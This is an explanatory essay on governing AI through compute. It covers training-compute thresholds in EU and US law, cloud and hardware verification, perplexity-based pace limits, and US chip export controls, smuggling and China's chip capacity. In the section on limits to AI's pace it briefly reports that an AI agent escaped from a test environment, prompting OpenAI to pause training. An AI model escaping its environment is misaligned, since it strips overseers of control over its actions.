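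Most countries will pay foreign developers for access to their models. These countries' bargaining power depends on their next-best option, which is usually an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. Running such a model for a hospital system or a tax office takes far fewer chips than training it, and a foreign developer can't withdraw weights that the government already has.

More countries could train a model of that kind than could train a frontier model. The final run for Kimi K2.5 would take about 5.4 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation. Even at the $6.53 an hour that H200s cost in late November 2026, it would cost $35 million. If experiments took the same share of computing as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be roughly $150 million to $290 million, before salaries. Many governments could afford this, but they would also need engineers who know how to do it, and the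 result might be no better than a model they could download for free. The strongest reason to train one anyway is that the companies now giving such models away, most of them Chinese, could stop.

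## Compute as a point of control for regulators

Governments that host data centres, or have authority over the companies that build them, can also use compute to regulate AI. Sastry and colleagues made the most detailed case for this in 2024. They argue that compute has four useful properties:

- *Detectability*: large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide.
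- *Excludability*: a chip is a physical object, so its owner or a government can keep people from using it.
- *Quantifiability*: inspectors can count chips, and developers can count operations.
- *Concentrated supply*: a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips, so rules for those companies affect nearly everyone who buys them.

Data, algorithms, trained models and skilled people are all harder for regulators to control than compute. Sastry and colleagues rate compute as the most excludable of these inputs, and it is also easier to detect and measure. A data set or a secret method can be stored on a drive that is easy to hide. There is no unit for the quality of an idea, and the size of a weights file is a poor measure of what the model can do. Researchers are easy to count, but a government can't ration them without restricting where people may work.

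Sastry and colleagues think these properties can give governments three capacities. One is visibility, or knowing who is developing what. For example, a government could require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs. Another is allocation, or influencing who gets to build AI and for what purpose. A government might reserve chip time for research on defences against cyberattacks. The last is enforcement. For example, chipmakers could build chips that exchange data quickly only within small groups. These chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they would be bad at training a very large model, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data during training.

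The nineteen co-authors disagreed about which of these mechanisms would be desirable, if any. So far governments have mostly legislated for visibility.

### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

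| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger companies also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

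A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

California's law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to publish evidence about those practices, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

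Revenue tests exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. By Denain and Wu's cost formula, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 93 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, which costs $140 million to $280 million at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Few start-ups can afford that. Many can afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs a tenth as much, although it would have cost about $60 million at the rental prices of late November 2026.

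In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a federal bill drafted by Anthropic because it would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A threshold based on revenue would address much of this objection, but it would also exempt a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet, possibly including one that keeps its best model for its own research.

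### How a fixed threshold loses its force

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how poorly the thresholds can track capability.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index, but only GPT-5 is above the European compute threshold. If the rather speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, even GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025, was below the American threshold.

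Better methods make this problem worse over time. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and that methods become three times as efficient every year. After *t* years the capability takes

C(t) = 10^26 ÷ 3^*t*

Meanwhile the largest developers may use more compute for each new model. The table assumes that their biggest runs grow fourfold a year.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for today's capability | FLOP in the largest run |
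|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After two years, developers can reach the original capability with a ninth of the compute, far below the threshold. After three, the compute they need is below even the European threshold. If methods improve by only 30% a year, as Byrnes believes, the required compute takes almost nine years to fall tenfold, instead of about two.

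Regulators therefore have to decide what a threshold is for. They have to keep lowering it to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, or keep raising it to catch only the most advanced models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would spare ordinary developers, but it would also exempt more developers with near-frontier models from the duties. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

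A threshold could also count the compute behind a model's training data. The proposal Keep the Future Human would add the compute used to train a stronger model to the total for any model distilled from it. Under that rule, Kimi K2.5's total might be much higher if Moonshot trained it on another model's answers. But a developer that distils a competitor's model usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used, and it has a strong incentive not to disclose the distillation.

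### Thinking time, scattered training and small dangerous models

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains by working longer on each question. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then let it think a hundred times longer about hard problems without adding to the training total. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that growth in this kind of inference could undermine regulation based on training-compute thresholds. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) similarly argues that lawmakers had assumed progress came from ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, just when companies were turning to reasoning models.

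Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so Caputo's suggestion that it might be stalling looks weaker. The objection about inference still stands, though part of the answer is that inference needs chips too. A single copy of a model is easy to hide, but thousands of agents running continuously need a data centre. Keep the Future Human therefore proposes limiting training to a total of 10^27 FLOP and inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

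Developers might also spread one training run over many sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 42,000 H100s for three months. That many chips would be conspicuous in a single building, but twenty sites with about 2,000 each would look like ordinary data centres. A 2023 order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, a threshold far above the capacity of any of the twenty sites.

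Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, however, so regulators could still check who bought or rented them. Distributed training therefore probably reduces the usefulness of building inspections more than that of sales and rental records. It is also harder to do, because the sites have to communicate with each other.

Some dangerous models need very little compute. Biden's order therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it would still miss a model the size of AlphaFold 2. Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses of compute need other kinds of regulation. For biology, a government could regulate the laboratories that make DNA to order, because someone who wants to misuse a biological model still has to get the material made.

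### Privacy and state power

Detailed reports on computing could expose trade secrets. A competitor might infer from a sudden increase in a company's chip use that a new model is coming, and close inspection of the company's workloads could reveal customers' data. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone and to use techniques that reveal as little as possible. Ansari describes a proposal in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

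A government that controls compute could also misuse that control. It might give chips to friendly companies, or cut off a developer whose model criticises the president. A remote off switch carries far more of this risk than reporting rules do. Sastry and colleagues suggest legal safeguards and regular reviews. They also discuss multiparty control, under which no single party could approve or block a risky training run.

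These safeguards could become harder to maintain as methods improve. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, the capability that takes 42,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in three years and under 200 in five. A government that wanted to prevent anyone else from having it would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including those at universities and ordinary businesses. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's website, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever warned that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

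Compute rules are easier to defend as a way to delay the spread of a capability than as a way to keep it scarce indefinitely. A delay gives people time to prepare, and inspections can be limited to large data centres. Indefinite scarcity would require a much more intrusive government.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

Cloud companies already keep many of the records a regulator would want. To bill their customers, they track the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are connected. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms and considers these records usable now.

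According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Regulators could help address this basic weakness of current law by comparing a developer's figure with its cloud bill.

Comparing a developer's reported compute with its cloud company's records would give only a rough check. Suppose that a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, and the cloud company's records show 150 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed, they performed between 8 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 operations, so the developer may be telling the truth or may be well over the threshold. Billing records also don't separate the final run from experiments, which often use most of the compute. The records can expose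 a developer that understates its compute tenfold, but they can't show whether a developer near the threshold has crossed it.

They would also leave out a lot of frontier development. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so another company has records of what they use. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use chips that their parent companies own, so the records are held by the same company that develops the models. By Epoch AI's estimates, these three had just over half of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025.

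Even an outside cloud company may not report impartially on an AI developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and earn billions renting it computing power, so they would lose money if a regulator stopped one of its training runs. They also compete with Anthropic, which gives it a reason to object if they collect more information about its work. A legal duty to keep standard records, with penalties for false ones, would help counter the cloud companies' financial interest in protecting Anthropic. If the records went to a regulator without the cloud company's own AI staff seeing them, that would help address Anthropic's concern about competitors.

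Regulators could also require cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, as banks do. Ansari thinks this could be done soon. But one provider can't see what a customer rents from another, so somebody would have to combine the providers' records.

### Verification in hardware

Regulators who want to check developers without relying on anyone's word would need evidence from the machines. The table gives Ansari's ratings of some of the main options.

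| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Miss privately owned chips |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative customers | Untested against customers who try to fool it |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for finding large sites | Can't show what the chips are doing |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Providers don't share records |
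| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. That would still produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would find 9 or 10 of the runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. A regulator could use the alarms to decide where to ask questions, but not as proof of a violation.

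Power monitoring has a similar limit. It can reveal a large data centre, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared one, but a climate simulation may draw as much power as AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection gives false alarms.

A meter on the chip would be much more informative. In one design, each chip contains about 10,000 small security circuits, and each circuit stops working when a licence runs out. A circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or half a per cent. Another design puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and nobody has published measurements of how much.

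The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100s. But engineers built these to find faults in software, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. They might be good enough for domestic rules that companies mostly want to follow.

According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and it would take another four years for enough metered chips to come into use. If they started at the end of 2026, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The four-year stage could be shorter if the stock of AI chips keeps growing as it has. If the stock tripled every year and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would make up 4% of the total after three years.

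The methods that an international treaty would need most are the least developed. A company that breaks a domestic rule risks fines and exposure by whistleblowers, but a government that breaks a treaty may control inspectors' access to the site. Ansari therefore argues that designers should aim for chips that show signs of tampering rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals that a government can't break without leaving evidence.

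Chip manufacturing may become less concentrated. If more countries learn to make advanced chips before secure meters are ready, more governments will have to agree to install the meters.

### The dispute over limits on the pace of AI

In late 2026 the leading developers began to argue publicly about limits on AI progress. In September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards.

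On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity.

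Eight days later Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They say the limits would let developers keep building smarter AI without people giving up control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. When an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says put it at a commercial disadvantage. Shared limits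 would spread the commercial cost of such pauses among competitors.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it accounts for more efficient training methods, such as one that needs a third of the compute. That matters more if AI researchers are now making training much more efficient.

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Developers held back by the limit could also use the time to find better ways to train.

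OpenAI's data support Kaplan's first point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexity. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years, including the whole switch to reasoning models.

Mowshowitz also warns that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln *p* of 50. One divides the passage into 25 tokens, for an average of 2 per token and a perplexity of 7.4. The other divides it into 20, for an average of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. Laboratories could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. They would also need to agree on a test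 text that none of their models had seen, and keep it secret from the people who choose the training data.

Some of these problems matter less if each developer only tracks its own models. A sudden drop in the perplexity of one developer's models would be a good reason to examine its next model more closely, even if nobody could compare the figure with a competitor's. A binding limit would need a more reliable measure, because a developer close to the limit could gain a lot by manipulating the measure.

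### Whether to measure inputs or results

Regulators could measure AI at several points between the chips and the harm.

| Measure | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | Before training | Better methods, distillation, thinking time |
| Perplexity | After the first stage of training | Reinforcement learning, thinking time |
| Capability tests | After training | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
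| Actual harm | After someone uses the model | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

Measures taken later in a model's development are closer to what regulators care about, but they leave less time to act. By the time a test shows that a model can attack power grids, the weights exist and somebody could steal them. Planned compute is a poor guide to danger, but a regulator can ask about it months earlier.

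Regulators can reasonably use compute to decide which developers to examine, and tests to decide what to prohibit. A measure has to be more accurate when a mistake would do more harm. If developers that cross a compute threshold only have to file a report and allow tests, a harmless developer faces some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake could ruin a company if crossing the threshold meant it couldn't release its model.

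Anthropic's draft bill apparently combined a compute threshold with a harm threshold. It used 10^25 FLOP to define frontier models, but let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Sacks's objection to the compute threshold is weaker if most of the start-ups above it would only have to take some tests. The objection would still matter if the tests were expensive or the reporting excessive, though a revenue threshold or free public testing could reduce that burden.

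Regulators also need a way to select models below the compute threshold for testing. A follower whose model matches GPT-5 with a tenth of the compute should face the same tests as OpenAI, and regulators could identify it from its public benchmark results alone. The AI Act allows this, because the European Commission can designate smaller models as models with systemic risk.

If a company used its best model only for its own research, outsiders might see no product and no benchmark scores. The company would still need many chips to train and run the model, so asking about compute may be the only routine way for a regulator to learn that the model exists.

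## Export controls on chips and remote computing

Reporting duties and capability tests work only on companies that a government can compel to cooperate. The United States can't compel a developer in Hangzhou or Beijing, and it can't stop that developer from reading published papers or downloading published weights. But American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the factories that make them depend on American tools and software, so the United States can try to keep the chips from that developer.

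Restricting a developer's access to chips can be worth doing even after knowledge of how to build AI models has spread, because the developer still needs chips to use that knowledge. A control that starts late still has some effect, since the developer has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. Its models will still improve as methods do, but it may stay further behind than it would without the control.

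### From the first controls to licensed sales

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip limit depended on both computing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes about as fast as the H100 but communicates more slowly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that his company had noticed quite early that developers could work around the slower communication when training models. A year after the first controls, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set limits that no longer depended on communication speed. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which computes much more slowly but runs trained models well.

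In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend chip export controls to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms for chips and also covered the weights of some closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration promised a replacement but left the details open. For the next eighteen months, it was unclear which parts of the old guidance still applied.

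The administration also began to license sales of the H200 to China. Under terms published in the Federal Register (2026) that January, a seller's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. Production for China could not reduce the factory capacity available for American orders, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so the United States was now licensing a better chip than the H100 it had blocked in 2022, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were faster still.

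### How renting got around the controls

Until November 2026, American law mostly controlled where a chip went and did little to control who used it over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

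A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. It could send its program and data over the internet, train its model there and download the weights, while the chip stayed in Malaysia. Chips are excludable, but the data centre's owner controlled access to them and wanted paying customers.

Some companies specialised in selling Chinese customers remote access to chips. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in *China Gets Around US Sanctions Through the Cloud*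 (ServerNews, 2026). By comparison, OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

By August 2026, an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to these rentals.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the controls to rented computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is. Officials decide applications case by case.

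The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP multiplies its peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The second factor makes different number formats comparable, because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the TPP stays the same. The threshold therefore corresponds to

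12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 300 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each of which counts as 2.5 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards. At 30% utilisation, it would take about ten months to complete the final training run of Kimi K2.5 and more than thirteen years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But it is enough for most academic research and for serving a finished model to a modest number of users. The threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site, but a Chinese start-up can still rent a few hundred chips without anyone needing a licence.

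A developer might try to rent just under the limit at fifty or sixty sites. The rule covers this by adding together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across many sites would presumably link them, but running separate copies of a finished model at unconnected sites might not.

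The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. An operator that bought its chips lawfully needs a licence if it later starts selling that much computing power to Chinese customers. Operators that were already selling that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may lose access to future exports.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. But recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, so someone will have to check that data centres claiming the exemption aren't using their chips to train other kinds of models.

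The second part of the rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent don't need these licences if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, which will probably push the region's customers towards the largest American cloud companies.

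The third part concerns chip factories. A Chinese company that can't buy an AI chip might design its own and order it from TSMC, describing it as less powerful than it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) already required factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data-centre chip unless they had good evidence that it wasn't. The 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its parent, comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

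How well the rule works depends on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which may not be enthusiastic about it. The announcement from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end.

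Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States. They may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, known as RASA, and SemiAnalysis expects it or a similar measure to move forward.

### How many chips reach China anyway

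On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that his company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nobody knows exactly how many chips have arrived this way.

Nanos and colleagues put the figure at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If these chips use power about as efficiently as OpenAI's fleet did at the end of 2025, they have the computing power of roughly 1.4 million H100s. The estimate comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders can't check most of it.

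The public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first and China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The mismatch alone doesn't prove that anything illegal happened, because China may buy ordinary servers freely, but the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that they contain AI chips.

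Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server held eight Blackwell chips, that would be 220,000 chips, equivalent to about 550,000 H100s. Some of the servers could be H200 servers that Washington had licensed. The public figures are evidence of large-scale smuggling, though probably of less than the 1.5 gigawatts.

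Black-market prices show that the controls still have some effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that racks of Nvidia's B300 chips were selling in China for as much as $2.8 million in early November. The price had surged, though rents for legal chips had also been rising for most of the year. Nvidia had told its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers.

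Enforcement tightened that month. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its list of restricted buyers. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centres that had signed Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Its 2026 flagship chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the gaps in chip count and throughput gives Nvidia a lead of roughly 25 times in total computing power.

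Export controls account for much of Huawei's lag behind Nvidia. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits fewer transistors into the same area than TSMC does. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate with bigger chips, lower-precision arithmetic and systems that connect 8,192 chips. It also plans to start stacking layers of processors in 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans to do this in 2028. Somala and Bye think Huawei will stay about four years behind in both chip performance and total output until 2030.

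The table compares three sources of AI compute for Chinese companies. The figures are rough and measure different things. The first is a year's capacity, the second is a stock built up over several years, and the third is a year's production.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, 2026 | 1 million | ServerNews |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Up to 1.4 million | Nanos and colleagues' 1.5 gigawatts |
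| Huawei's output in 2026 | About 0.75 million | Somala and Bye, at half an H100 per chip |

If these estimates are even roughly right, China got more compute through the gaps in the controls than from a year of Huawei's production. Closing the gaps could therefore greatly reduce the compute China gets.

One of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, shows the same shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied the site using satellite images. They identified the cooling equipment on each building and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. The computers in the four buildings suited to AI could use up to 286 megawatts in total. Huawei's sales figures suggest that the three buildings already in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each counted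 as 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips.

Horinger's total computing capacity is estimated at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing only the largest sites can understate China's compute, because China may spread its chips over more sites. Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

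Buildings and electricity seem to limit China less than chips do. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China has more than two fifths of the US capacity but can make only a small fraction as many AI chips.

### Two scenarios to 2030

The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how the gap would change under two American policies. It measures the gap by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms in any country.

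In the first scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and revoke the H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that the United States closes the unofficial routes. For each policy, Rhodium considers both slow and fast growth in China's chip production.

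| Policy | Gap in 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese production | 2030, fast Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Robust enforcement widens China's compute gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 its effect depends heavily on Chinese factories. If they do badly, the gap is 17 times under robust enforcement and 5 times under the transactional policy, compared with 5 times and 3 times if they do well.

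Comparing the columns this way assumes that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese production grows, which opponents of the controls dispute. Suppose strict controls cause the fast growth and continued access would have kept it slow. The right comparison would then be between enforcement with fast production and the transactional policy with slow production, and the gap in 2030 would be fivefold in both cases. Enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead around 2027 but no lasting benefit.

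A compute gap also looks smaller in months. If both sides share the same methods and their effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a leader and a follower, then

lag in years = ln(gap) ÷ ln 12

A 7-fold gap gives a lag of about nine months and a 12-fold gap a lag of a year, so enforcement would lengthen the lag by less than three months in 2027. A two-year lag would require a 144-fold gap. The lag would be longer if compute grew more slowly or American developers kept their best methods secret, and shorter if distillation made up part of the gap. The formula also treats each country as a single developer, although a country with a twelfth of the compute could give most of it to one company.

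Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will probably lead to an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two.

### The case for tight controls

Amodei's case for export controls depends on timing. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period for powerful AI would come in 2026 or 2027, or in 2030 at the latest. If he is right, the controls would achieve their purpose even if they stopped working after 2030.

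Amodei also made a safety argument for export controls. A government can make all its own developers follow the same law, so that none of them loses by being careful, but no such law binds both the United States and China. If the two countries are level in AI, each has reason not to slow down, and opponents of American safety laws can argue that China will overtake the United States, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct." But with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

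A country could also get that lead by accelerating, but this would use up time needed for safety work, while slowing its rival would not. By late 2026 Anthropic was calling for speed limits on frontier development. Rhodium Group points out that, on this view, the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too.

Amodei thought smugglers would always get tens of thousands of chips through but would struggle with a million, because trade worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide. SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests he was too optimistic about enforcement as it stood, though the total may include several years of smuggling. Renting worried him less because an American supplier can cut off access at once, whereas a company that owns chips can keep training models. He still thought large-scale renting would have to stop at some point.

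The safety argument depends on a bigger lead than the controls seem able to provide. By the formula above, a 12-fold gap gives American developers a one-year lead, and a six-month pause would use half of it. Shorter delays, to test a model or repair software before attackers have the same tools, look more realistic.

### The case for selling

Huang wants the rest of the world to depend on American hardware. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he said the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also thinks the United States should have first access to the most advanced chips, and to more of them than any other country. He therefore accepts some limits on exports, and the dispute is about how much to sell within those limits.

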